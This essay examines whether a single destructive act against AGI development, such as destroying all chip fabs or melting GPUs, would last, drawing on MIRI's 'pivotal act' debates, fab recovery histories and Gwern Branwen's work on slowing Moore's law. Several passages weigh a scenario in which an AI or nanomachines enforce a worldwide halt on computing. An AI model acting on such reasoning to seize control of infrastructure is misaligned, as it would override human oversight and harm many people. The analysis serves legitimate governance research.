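# Would a single act against AGI development last? Recovery, repeated intervention and standing enforcement

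## What it means for an intervention to last

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some researchers think that a group that builds AGI without knowing how to control it could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction, and a few of them have asked whether one destructive or disabling act could keep everyone from building it. The usual proposed target is hardware, either the world's stock of AI chips or the factories that make them. The usual reply is that people rebuild factories and keep their knowledge, so the act only delays AGI unless somebody continues to enforce the halt. The length of the delay depends on how developers make AI models and which parts of that work an outsider can reach.

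### How developers make a large model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. To set the weights, a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. This process is a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, says that the first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and many writers use that name loosely for all AI chips. They sit together in a data centre, an industrial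 building with the power, cooling and fast cabling that let them work as one machine.

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running it takes much less hardware than training it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open weights"), and nobody can recall them after that. So the loss of almost every AI chip on Earth would end large training runs, but not necessarily the use of existing models.

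Sastry and colleagues divide the technical inputs to a model into data, algorithms (the methods of training) and compute (computing power, often counted in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations, or FLOP). Skilled people have to supply and combine all three. Compute is the easiest of these inputs for an outsider to find and control. Large data centres are hard to hide because they cover the area of several football fields and draw as much electricity as a town. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it or lock others out, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies it. Anyone with access to a building can count the chips in it and look up what each can do. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC in Taiwan making the large majority of the most advanced chips on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

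Data and algorithms are much harder to control. Once a researcher has posted a paper online, readers can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Sastry and colleagues wrote about regulation, not destruction, but the features that let a regulator count and withhold chips also make chips the natural target for anyone who wants to stop AI development by force. Operators could still hide a data centre underground or inside another kind of industrial plant, though as of 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. A more serious difficulty is that factories can replace chips, and an outsider cannot reliably destroy the methods, weights and skills that make replacing them worth the money.

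### Pivotal acts and the acute risk period

Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call one decisive action of this sort a "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an entry on the term in 2015 for the reference site Arbital. The entry is now on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place. He defined a pivotal act as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, writers use the term for an action that changes the world's situation so much that it ends, or greatly reduces, the danger from unsafe AGI.

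Yudkowsky made the definition strict because he worried that grant-seekers would stretch the word "pivotal" to cover whatever they already wanted to do. Someone could call a paper about unemployed truck drivers pivotal, for instance, by arguing that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences and the dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that makes the dealer one per cent slower matters little, but one that permanently stops any ace from appearing matters enormously, though it isn't necessarily good. Much of the dispute over one-shot acts is about whether destroying the world's chips would be more like slowing the dealer or permanently stopping the aces.

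Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs. He explained in a comment under Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Critch would rather see many institutions bring about a comparable change piece by piece.

The companion term, "acute risk period", is the time during which some group could cause a global catastrophe by building unsafe AGI. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it more widely, to include nuclear war and any other means of destroying civilisation.) MIRI (2017) used the term in a fundraising text, which argued that a good long-run future requires a "stable period" in which people can improve their judgement and solve the alignment problem without hurry. Before that period can begin, MIRI argued, somebody has to end the acute risk period. At the time, MIRI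 expected to do this with an aligned AGI that would carry out a small set of engineering tasks.

MIRI has since shifted its emphasis. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research, and by 2026 members of its technical governance team were proposing a treaty. The terms come from a fairly small circle. One irritated reader on LessWrong guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital describes were about half a dozen people talking in the MIRI office. The distinction is still useful, because many plans sound helpful but would never end the danger.

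### A delay, an enforced halt and a permanent end

A one-shot intervention destroys or disables something once, with no later effort to keep others from restoring it. Standing enforcement is a lasting capacity to detect and stop attempts at restoration.

After a delay, developers pick up where they left off, and the danger returns without anyone having to break a rule. An enforced halt lasts as long as someone keeps looking for new attempts and can stop the ones they find. It fails if the enforcer loses power, loses interest or overlooks a project. A permanent end would last even if nobody enforced it. For MIRI, this meant a world in which nobody can cause a catastrophe with AGI, and MIRI hoped that future would include fully aligned AGI.

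By these definitions, a one-shot intervention cannot produce an enforced halt, because it has no enforcer. It produces a delay or, if it somehow makes recovery impossible, a permanent end.

Whether an intervention is a halt or only a delay also depends on whom it binds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until developers can build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) safely, which they think could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and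 Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence. Still, it seems right that a halt binding only the leaders would amount to a short delay.

### Long enough for what?

Whether a delay is long enough depends on what it is for. Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, complained that people were applying the term to anything that would put AGI off "for a few years or decades". A commenter on the post conceded that such a delay could qualify if it came with a way to turn the time into a lasting good outcome. On this view, six years are enough if a second plan is sure to succeed once humanity has survived six years after the arrival of AGI. Otherwise, those who cause the delay must be able to extend it for as long as they need. The commenter preferred an extendable delay because forecasts that people will achieve something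 very new within a fixed number of years so often turn out wrong.

That preference matters a good deal for the choice between a single act and standing enforcement. The damage a single act does determines how long its effect lasts, and that time can't be extended if the work turns out to need fifteen years instead of ten. Standing enforcement can continue for longer, at least in principle.

The timing of a delay matters too. Another commenter's favoured plan was to delay AGI by ten years and spend them on the alignment problem, which he expected to be much easier once researchers know what AGI looks like. If he is right, a ten-year delay well before AGI would help alignment less than one just before it. Losing most AI chips would also take away hardware that alignment researchers use for experiments, so their work would not proceed normally for the whole delay. Governments can negotiate a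 treaty or train inspectors without any large training runs, but they need enough time to agree before they forget why they wanted to. The same delay could quite possibly give them ample time to draft a treaty but give researchers far too little to solve alignment.

### Four routes of recovery

Whatever the purpose, the delay lasts until developers have recovered. They can do so by four routes, and would probably use all of them at once:

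1. Chips that survive. Owners keep AI chips in many countries and many buildings, so some would probably escape. Methods of training across several data centres at once, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as reducing the need for one large central site, make scattered leftovers more useful than they used to be.
2. Newly made chips. Chip factories, or fabs, that still stand can resume production, and companies can rebuild the others. This route is expensive and slow, since the supply chain has so few firms at its critical steps.
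3. Methods that need fewer chips. Researchers keep raising algorithmic efficiency, the AI performance that a given amount of compute yields. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation cannot by itself push past the best existing model, but after a loss of chips it would help developers to spread the abilities of any model whose weights survived.
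4. People who still know how. Engineers who have run a fab or a large training run hold tacit knowledge, skill that comes with practice and that nobody can fully write down. As long as they live and can work together, they need not learn it all again.

Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, gives a common measure for these routes. Recovery time is the time from an intervention until developers regain the effective compute they had on the day it happened. If half of the world's AI chips survive and researchers then find methods twice as efficient, developers have recovered without any new chips. How soon this happens depends on how fast methods improve, so counting only destroyed hardware overstates the delay.

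Anyone enforcing a halt has to watch the same routes. Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition of states locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. The research restrictions would presumably be the hardest to police, because an idea gives off no heat, draws no power, and can be passed on in conversation.

### Which cases bear on the question

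Nobody has carried out a one-shot intervention against AI on anything like this scale, so the evidence has to come from proposals, the economics of chips, and states that destroyed or withheld some other technology and then saw what came back. Of the eight cases here, four concern recovery: a 2021 forum exchange about the loss of every chip factory, the time chip manufacturing takes to recover, the fall in the compute needed for a given level of AI performance, and the military strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The nuclear strikes have a track record, which the AI proposals lack, although a bombed reactor is an imperfect stand-in for a worldwide industry with thousands of customers. The other four cases concern continued enforcement. The US has controlled chip exports since 2022 to keep compute from a rival. Two other cases exist only on paper: a standing threat by rival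 states to sabotage each other's AI projects, and an international halt with limits that tighten as methods improve. The last case concerns who could enforce a halt and how much power over everyone else that would give them.

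## Destroying every chip factory: the 2021 argument that it would not be enough

Most of the argument that such an act would only buy time appears in one short exchange from November 2021. That month MIRI published the log of a long debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky about alignment, and readers argued in the comments. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon recalled that the term "pivotal act" caught on quickly after MIRI released these conversations, and thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition.

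In the debate, Yudkowsky said he feared that after some group first built AGI, there would be at best a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. Somebody would have to use that period to stop groups that built it later from destroying the world. He thought this would take a superintelligence, since otherwise people could already do it, and he knew of no act within human power that would work.

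A commenter gave the example of destroying every semiconductor fab on Earth with nuclear weapons, which would kill a great many people but would not require AI.

### Two ways back

Somebody replied that destroying every chip factory would be a big event but not a pivotal one. A generation later, either people would have rebuilt the fabs and everyone would be in the same position as before, or algorithms would have improved until the old GPU server farms could run AGI. The world would be different after losing its fabs ten years earlier, but not obviously better.

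Rebuilding the fabs or improving the algorithms would each be enough to bring the danger back, so anyone who wants to prevent AGI has to prevent both, and a strike on the fabs prevents neither permanently. Rebuilding is at least slow, expensive and easy to see. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence that it would take "a generation", or ten years, and how long it takes is a question for the chip industry. Better algorithms are a worse problem for the proposal because they don't need fabs. Developers would still own all their AI chips the day after the strike, so their effective compute would be the same. They would lose only the chips they had been going to buy.

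### Would ten years count?

One defender of the proposal argued that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would be five to twenty times as long as people would otherwise have to solve alignment, which should surely count as "pivotal". The defender added that with AGI so close, it might be right to go "full Butlerian Jihad", after the war on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and ban fabs altogether. Unlike destroying the factories once, a ban would need someone to enforce it.

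In 2021 the defender offered this only as a supposition. By October 2026 some forecasts had come close to it. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a looser standard than AGI, and October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert date of 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. By the commenter's arithmetic, ten years is about five times the wait until 2028, less than twice the wait until 2032 and under half the wait until 2050. So the case for calling ten years pivotal is much stronger for people who hold the shortest forecasts, and there are more reasons to hold them now than in 2021.

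Whether losing the fabs would delay AGI by ten years depends on how soon AGI was expected and how much of the progress would have come from new chips. The shorter the forecast, the more it has to rely on chips that already exist. Suppose that AGI needs some fixed multiple of today's effective compute, and that developers approach it partly by adding chips and partly by improving their methods. Let *a* be the share of the doublings in effective compute that comes from better methods. If nobody can add chips, better methods have to supply all the doublings, and a wait of *T* years becomes *T*/*a*. If the two sources contribute equally, the wait doubles, so two years become four and six months become a year. The wait would be five times as long only if new chips would otherwise have supplied four-fifths of the doublings, and twenty times as long only if they would have supplied 95 per cent.

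This model is crude. It probably understates the delay in one way, because chips wear out and researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on more chips. It overstates the delay in another, because owners could move chips from serving customers to training. Still, the direction seems right. Destroying the fabs adds the most years when AGI is far off and needs far more hardware than the world has, but then ten years is a small addition to a long wait. If AGI is six months away, the developers about to build it mostly have their chips already, so destroying the fabs would delay them less.

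The multiplier in the 2021 comment counts calendar years and doesn't measure how much alignment research people would get done in them, which is especially uncertain after a nuclear attack. In a later forum exchange about whether the US government could bomb all the advanced fabs, one participant thought that many ways of slowing hardware would improve the situation, and guessed that the world could stay safely at the hardware of the 2010s. But the participant admitted to being confused about what to do without a plan for using the years of limited hardware to make progress on alignment.

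### What the definition allowed

The proposal's defender then asked whether anything except solving alignment would count as pivotal. If nothing would, the argument seemed to imply that people who can't find a safe way to solve alignment should consider dangerous ones.

The answer included a long quotation from an Arbital page that was edited that week. Until then, the page's billion-year test had covered bad events as well as good ones, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe and an act that prevented this both counted as pivotal events. One participant found that confusing, since the question "how hard do pivotal acts tend to be?" has wildly different answers depending on whether destroying the world is one of them. On 16 November 2021, after checking with Yudkowsky, this participant edited the page to require that the difference be *positive*. The page now calls the bad events existential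 catastrophes.

The older page also listed examples. One pivotal event was preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. In the quoted phrase, it is an advantage that the prevention ends, presumably because a permanent bar might also keep people from ever building a good superintelligence. The phrase doesn't imply that prevention that lapses by accident would be enough. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies was listed as a borderline case. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market were listed as not pivotal.

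The defender concluded from this that destroying every fab would also be borderline, and that every outcome that is both pivotal and good depends on solving alignment. The first conclusion is generous, because the earlier borderline example included permanent monitoring by a single world government. A strike on the fabs would include no monitoring, so it ought to rank lower.

The revised wording supported the defender better, because it counts events that drastically increase the probability of a win as well as those that settle it. A delay could do that. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 5 per cent chance of solving alignment in any given year. Ten extra years would raise their total chance from 5 per cent to about 43 per cent, which most people would call drastic. If the yearly chance is half a per cent, the same ten years would raise the total from half a per cent to about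 5 per cent. That is a larger multiple, but people would still probably lose. Whether a ten-year delay is pivotal therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and neither side of the thread had an estimate of that.

An example in Arbital's *Pivotal act* also partly supports the defender. It imagines fifty researchers racing the rest of the world at equal speed, until somebody uses a limited AI to upload them (copy their minds onto computers) and run them very fast. They still have to solve the problem afterwards, but they now have practically unlimited time to check their work. Uploading them counts as pivotal, so gaining time can qualify. But the uploaded researchers gain far more than ten years on their rivals, and their lead keeps growing for as long as the machines run.

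### The version that did count

A further comment gave an example of an act that would qualify without solving alignment for good. Nanomachines (imagined microscopic robots, working all over the planet) would melt all the GPU farms and also keep anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. This would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock" rather than cause a "brief spasmodic costly delay".

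The limit of one networked GPU is extremely strict. A training run on the scale of today's leading models, say 100,000 chips for three months, would take a single chip 25,000 years. For one chip to finish in three months, researchers would have to cut the compute required by a factor of 100,000, or about seventeen halvings, and fit the model into one chip's memory. That would be a lot to achieve through better methods alone, though each halving would weaken a fixed limit.

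In this scenario, preventing the use of AI chips matters more than melting the existing ones. If every GPU farm were melted but nothing else were done, the fabs and their engineers would remain, customers would order replacements, and the result would be the kind of delay that the original reply had dismissed. If an enforcer could instead find any system of networked AI chips, old or new, and stop its owner from using it, the existing farms could stay in their buildings with their chips disconnected, and nobody could train a large model.

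However, the comment's version of the ban forbids only *new* systems, so melting is still needed to deal with the old ones. If the ban also covers old systems, melting them only makes enforcement easier, because nobody can secretly reconnect a melted chip.

Yudkowsky wrote something close to this in the same thread. He said that the difficulty of any act to stabilise the Earth includes the difficulty of what one must do to "prevent things from falling over immediately afterwards". He also called melting the GPUs unrealistic. The nanomachines would have to move through the open environment without harming people or vital infrastructure, and he thought that aligning an AI to manage this was a harder problem than the easiest pivotal act he could see. (The thread goes on to ask which government would back such a team, and what else it could threaten to melt. That is a question about the enforcer's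 power.)

Yudkowsky's later statement of the standard, in *AGI Ruin*, requires an act whose effect lasts more than a year. The passage, which Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, describes an act powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world "a year later". It also refers to preventing any other AGI from coming into existence, so the prevention can't be meant to end after a year. If a year were enough, destroying the fabs would meet the standard whenever AGI was more than a year away, and so would doing nothing.

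Some readers nevertheless thought the idea was to burn the GPUs only once. In another exchange, a commenter called destroying all GPUs a stalling tactic. The commenter argued that either an AI stays around to enforce the rule against GPUs, or somebody destroys them once and is probably in prison or dead by the time others make more. An enforcing AI also seemed contradictory to the commenter, because if it runs on GPUs then GPUs still exist, and if it doesn't, people evidently don't need them to build AGI. The contradiction disappears if the enforcer exempts its own hardware. Someone replied that they had never read Yudkowsky as proposing that the nanobots burn the GPUs once and then destroy themselves, and that burning GPUs persistently did seem pivotal.

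### Substitutes and evasion

Even the version with prevention met objections in the 2021 thread. The most concrete was that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, can do much of the same work as GPUs. The commenter vaguely recalled a paper from about five years earlier in which a group of CPUs matched the GPUs of the day, but warned that its authors all worked for Intel, which sells CPUs.

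The same comment describes a curve. Destroying no computers doesn't slow AGI at all, and destroying every computer suspends it indefinitely. In between, each further kind of machine that an enforcer removes slows AGI a little more and does more damage to an economy that runs on computers. If CPUs can stand in for GPUs, the enforcer has to move along the curve towards machines that everyone uses. (Even the far end needs upkeep, since people can build computers again. Another participant imagined a social consensus or religion that destroys anything made "in the image of a mind", which would amount to enforcement by believers.)

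CPUs would let AGI development continue, though very slowly. In the exchange about stalling, the person who defended the persistent version estimated that GPUs were roughly twenty times better than CPUs for training neural networks. If costs kept falling at their past rate, closing that gap would take more than half a decade. It would more likely take decades, because much of the past fall came from better GPUs and from the experiments that GPUs made cheap. The other side replied that some networks have mostly zero weights, which suits CPUs better. But developers generally have to train the full network before they can set most of its weights to zero, and attempts to avoid this had not worked.

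The same defender even suggested that progress might stop altogether, because each generation of fabs costs more, investors may refuse to pay, and people can lose a technology when nobody remembers how to make it. This is about the best argument available that a halt could become permanent on its own. But it assumes that nobody can use GPUs in the meantime. After a single act with no enforcer, investors could order GPUs, which already work.

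A second objection in the 2021 thread was that chip designers could adapt. The enforcer's machines would need some feature to tell a forbidden GPU from a permitted CPU. Designers would identify that feature and might design an AI chip without it. A rule that still worked after that might have to cover many more of the chips now in use. Another commenter asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer above 10^15 operations per second, and joked that humans would need an exception, since some rough estimates put the brain at about that speed. The same commenter asked what would happen to projects such as SETI@home, which spread its search for alien radio signals over volunteers' home computers. Each machine could stay below the threshold while the network went far above it.

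The reply to the point about chip designers was that keeping AGI development stopped might well take further acts, but whoever had carried out the first would have the capability to carry them out. This is fair within the hypothetical, since an actor who could find and melt every GPU farm on the planet could presumably find the next sort of chip too. But it also implies that somebody would have to stay on and change the rule whenever people found a way round it. The capability also comes from the imagined nanomachines. A government that had destroyed the world's fabs without them would not thereby be able to inspect the world's data centres.

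Participants in the exchange about bombing advanced fabs ran into the same difficulty. One first asked how the US government would keep its legitimacy and its ability to *continue* bombing afterwards, and whether it would merely have driven the work underground. Another doubted the last part, since a cutting-edge fab costs too much to build in secret, and thought negotiation and regulation would be much better than bombs. That doubt seems reasonable for fabs, but it doesn't apply to progress through algorithms, which doesn't require building anything conspicuous.

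More recent proposals from people with the same fears start from prevention. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the problem as preventing superintelligence for decades. Nobody knows where the critical thresholds lie, so in practice this means stopping AI research and development entirely, with separate measures to address better chips, larger training runs and improved algorithms. The chip measures depend on states being able to identify and monitor the relevant facilities and prevent new ones.

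The Substack post *systematically dismantle the ai compute* proposes that governments remove the hardware by agreement, without bombing anything. They would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips, so the owners would have much less reason to resist. The post still suggests programmes to stop anyone from resuming work on more powerful AI hardware, which might mean keeping the industry's former engineers under surveillance in case they start again in secret.

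## How long chip manufacturing takes to recover

Nobody has had to rebuild the world's chip industry, so any estimate of recovery time has to start from smaller cases. Earthquakes and fires have stopped individual fabs, whose owners published almost daily updates on their progress, and companies build new fabs every year. These cases give a fairly firm lower limit on the recovery time. The upper limit is much less certain, because in every case most of the industry was intact and ready to help.

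### Fabs that stopped and restarted

On 21 September 1999 an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 struck Taiwan. TSMC (1999) reported the same morning that its buildings and its air, water and power systems had withstood the earthquake. But it had lost its outside electricity supply. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual power on the third day and all of it on the fifth, when it was making 20 per cent of its usual number of wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print chips. The magazine puts production on the eighth day at 90 per cent. That looks too high, because TSMC said on 28 September that 90 per cent of its *machines* had been released for production and that it expected output to reach 80 per cent by the end of the month. TSMC also had to scrap about 28,000 wafers.

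UMC, Taiwan's second-largest chipmaker, had 90 per cent of its machinery running by 27 September. On 1 October, UMC (1999) announced that its Hsinchu plants were back to full production. A spokesman told the Taipei Times (1999) that recovery had taken eleven days and would have been quicker without the power cut. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that after the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC had more than 80 per cent of the tools at one Tainan site working again within about a day, and that its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer, were undamaged.

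In these cases the fabs lost power and some work in progress but hardly any equipment. The damage at the Naka plant of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas was closer to real destruction. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake brought down walls and ceilings, and people could walk in street shoes into clean rooms that normally keep out dust. The earthquake wrecked or damaged hundreds of precision machines, according to Matsuo (2015), *Implications of the Tohoku Earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism*. Ten days later Renesas expected to need six months just to restart mass production.

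Renesas restarted one line at its Naka plant on 1 June and the other on 6 June, a little under three months after the earthquake. A wafer then took about two months to pass through the plant, so customers did not get the first chips until August. Renesas (2011) expected supply to return to its old level by the end of September, but that forecast included chips from its other factories and from outside foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Matsuo reports that Renesas planned to get half of Naka's old capacity from these other sources by October, so Naka itself probably took longer to recover.

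Ten years later, on 19 March 2021, an electrical fault started a fire at Naka that destroyed 23 machines, according to Verdict. Production resumed on 17 April. Renesas had at first hoped to be back at full capacity by the end of May, but its *UPDATE 9* (2021) shows that capacity had reached only 88 per cent of its old level by then. The last replacement machine arrived on 27 May. Output reached 100 per cent on 24 June, fourteen weeks after the fire, and Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) forecast that shipments would catch up around the third week of July.

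### Building a new one

If a fab is beyond repair, its owner has to build another. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) found that the roughly 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was the fastest region, at 584 days. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which VerWey attributes partly to permits. Very large fabs did not take much longer than others, averaging between 655 and 731 days depending on the region. These figures exclude planning and permit applications, and a fab that has begun production usually needs more time to reach full output.

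TSMC's first advanced fab in Arizona took longer. TSMC (2020) announced it on 15 May 2020, with construction to start in 2021 and production in 2024. According to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), the company then struggled to find enough skilled staff to install the equipment and postponed full production to 2025. The fab entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, with a yield (the share of chips that work) comparable to that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. TSMC described this in its annual report as "earlier than scheduled", which is true only of the revised schedule. Reaching high-volume production took about four and a half years from the announcement, and between three and four from the start of construction. TSMC had also postponed its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

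TSMC's Arizona fab is a good example of what a determined and very experienced company can do in a place where it has not built such a fab before. The plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, less than 2 per cent of TSMC's output in 2024, when it shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million large wafers. Many of those wafers, however, carried older and simpler chips.

### Why a worldwide loss would take longer

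All of these recoveries depended on people and machines from elsewhere. In 1999 TSMC's equipment vendors had teams on site checking and repairing tools, and UMC thanked its suppliers for making its quick return possible. At Naka in 2011, more than 2,500 people a day at the peak came from carmakers, electronics firms, toolmakers and builders to work around the clock. After the 2021 fire, about 1,600 a day came, as Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) records, and Renesas could buy replacements for what had burned within ten weeks. A shortage of installers delayed TSMC's Arizona project even though it could draw on the profits and trained engineers of all the company's working fabs.

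If every fab were lost, all the owners would want the same installers and tools at once. Toolmakers can expand, but their own suppliers would be short of chips. Companies also couldn't shift production to a sister plant, as Renesas did, because no sister plant would be working. VerWey's figure of 635 fabs built in thirty years, or about 21 a year, gives a rough idea of how fast the industry can build, though most of those fabs were far from the leading edge.

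The most advanced lithography machines give a rough idea of how long the queue for replacements would be. Chipmakers began using them for volume production only around 2019, so the stock in late 2026 represents about seven years of deliveries. Replacing it would take toolmakers about seven years at their average pace over that period, or three and a half years at twice that pace. Their recent pace was faster than the average, so the true figure is probably closer to three and a half years.

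Naka is also a poor guide to leading-edge fabs because older equipment like Naka's is simpler to replace. The plant's lines made chips with features of 40 nanometres or more, several generations behind the processes used for AI chips.

However, AI companies could get their chips back before the world had rebuilt every fab. A large AI chip covers about 800 square millimetres, so roughly sixty fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If half of them worked, a fab making 20,000 wafers a month could produce about seven million such chips a year, though it would still need memory chips and packaging from other plants. A government that gave AI chips priority over phones and laptops would need only a few leading-edge fabs to restore the supply, and it would presumably build those first.

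### Would anyone pay to rebuild?

*Slowing Moore's Law*, which the independent writer Gwern Branwen published in 2012 and has since revised, suggests that the industry might not recover so readily. Moore's law is the long-running trend for chips to hold ever more transistors at a falling cost per transistor. Branwen asked whether governments could slow that trend, so that AI designed from scratch would arrive before "brain emulation", the copying of human brains onto computers. He was thinking mainly of regulation, and he argues that terrorism would not work.

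Branwen's case rests on economies of scale. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007, and TSMC projected $26 billion for one that it planned to start in 2015. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre generation, but only five at 22 or 20 nanometres. Branwen thinks the costs are too extreme for pressure on a few big fabs to push production into many small ones. Small fabs would also lose the benefit of the experience curve, economists' term for how manufacturers' costs fall and their products improve as they make more units. If research continued but all the fabs were gone, he writes, "the knowledge would be sterile", because people would have to make chips by hand in small quantities.

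This seems right for any period without fabs, but it doesn't show that such a period would be long. Branwen himself expected that losing the fabs in one country and its neighbours would delay progress by years rather than decades, because the industry would build new fabs elsewhere and expand the ones it still had.

Branwen's best evidence on recovery comes from hard drives. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with about a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. Western Digital restarted one plant that December, and worldwide shipments recovered in about eleven months, by September 2012. Prices took much longer. Backblaze, a backup company Branwen quotes, paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011, then as much as 6 cents, and did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013. Before the floods, the price of storage had halved roughly every twelve months. Branwen expected a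 dollar to buy about 79 gigabytes by August 2014 if the old trend resumed from its new, lower starting point, but it bought 33.

When Branwen posted the essay to a forum, one commenter objected that prices during a shortage don't reflect the cost of making drives, and predicted that they would return to the old trend by 2013. They didn't, but Branwen notes that the industry had meanwhile merged into three manufacturers, which would have slowed the fall in prices even without a flood. Still, the episode suggests that an industry can restore its output within a year without ever making up the lost progress.

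The same commenter had a stronger reply to the worry about money. Investors decide whether to build a fab based on what it will earn, not on what somebody lost on the old one. A disaster could bankrupt particular companies, but it would also make chips scarce and expensive, so new fabs would be very profitable. To keep investors away for good, the commenter wrote, an attacker would have to destroy fabs again and again until nobody expected to earn anything from them, which would be standing enforcement rather than a single act.

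Another commenter thought fabs were cheap, since many buyers would pay several times the current price for electronics if they had no alternative. Branwen doubted this, noting that the most expensive Intel processor he could find on sale cost about $1,050. He had also wondered whether TSMC, with revenue of about $14 billion in 2010, could survive the loss of one or two fabs. TSMC has since grown, which strengthens the commenters' case. In 2024 it had revenue of $90 billion and net income of $36.5 billion, so a single year's profit would cover the roughly $32 billion that Branwen's page gives for a fab of its planned 2028 generation. If TSMC lost all its fabs, it would have no income, and governments or customers would have to pay for new ones, which they very probably would.

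### The nuclear comparison

Branwen also claimed in the comments that stopping Moore's law would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that no rogue state had built a hydrogen bomb and that nobody had improved on American and Russian designs.

His opponent accepted that chips were physically harder to make, but thought the difficulty of restricting them was political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so the world's strongest states had a selfish reason to enforce it. Many of the countries best placed to build their own bombs already had some of the benefit of nuclear weapons through NATO. The opponent argued that an agreement to stop improving chips would hurt everyone who signed it, much as agreements to cut carbon emissions do, and that China would go ahead alone.

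Branwen answered that nuclear non-proliferation had largely succeeded, although most people had expected it to fail. He said that continuing Moore's law alone would be far harder for a country than copying a bomb, and more like having to build bombs a thousand times more powerful than any that existed, then doing it again. He asked how many decades China would need if it could buy nothing from foreign suppliers.

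The two were partly arguing about different things. Branwen's point is about advancing the frontier, and on that he is persuasive. But recovering from a loss of fabs only requires engineers to remake what they made before. That is closer to building an ordinary atomic bomb, which several poor or isolated countries have done. The evidence on hydrogen bombs has also weakened. In 2017 North Korea tested a device that it called a hydrogen bomb, and most outside estimates put the yield above 100 kilotons. China's attempts to replace foreign chip tools since the US export controls of 2022 directly test Branwen's question.

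The opponent's political argument also matters less for a single act than for a treaty, because nobody has to consent to losing their fabs. The argument applies again as soon as anyone tries to stop the rebuilding.

### Does the skill survive?

The estimate so far assumes that people who know how to run a fab will still know how when they get a new one. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from a 1995 paper by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. They argued, from the historical record and interviews with weapons designers, that designers learn judgement by working on real weapons alongside older colleagues, and that equations and drawings do not capture it. If design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the knowledge would die with the people who held it, and any later programme would be closer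 to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

As evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that the countries that followed the United States generally took longer to build a bomb, although they knew it could work. The Manhattan Project took about three years. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, but still needed more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. Smaller budgets must explain some of the difference. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense, since the documents and the knowledge that a bomb is possible would remain.

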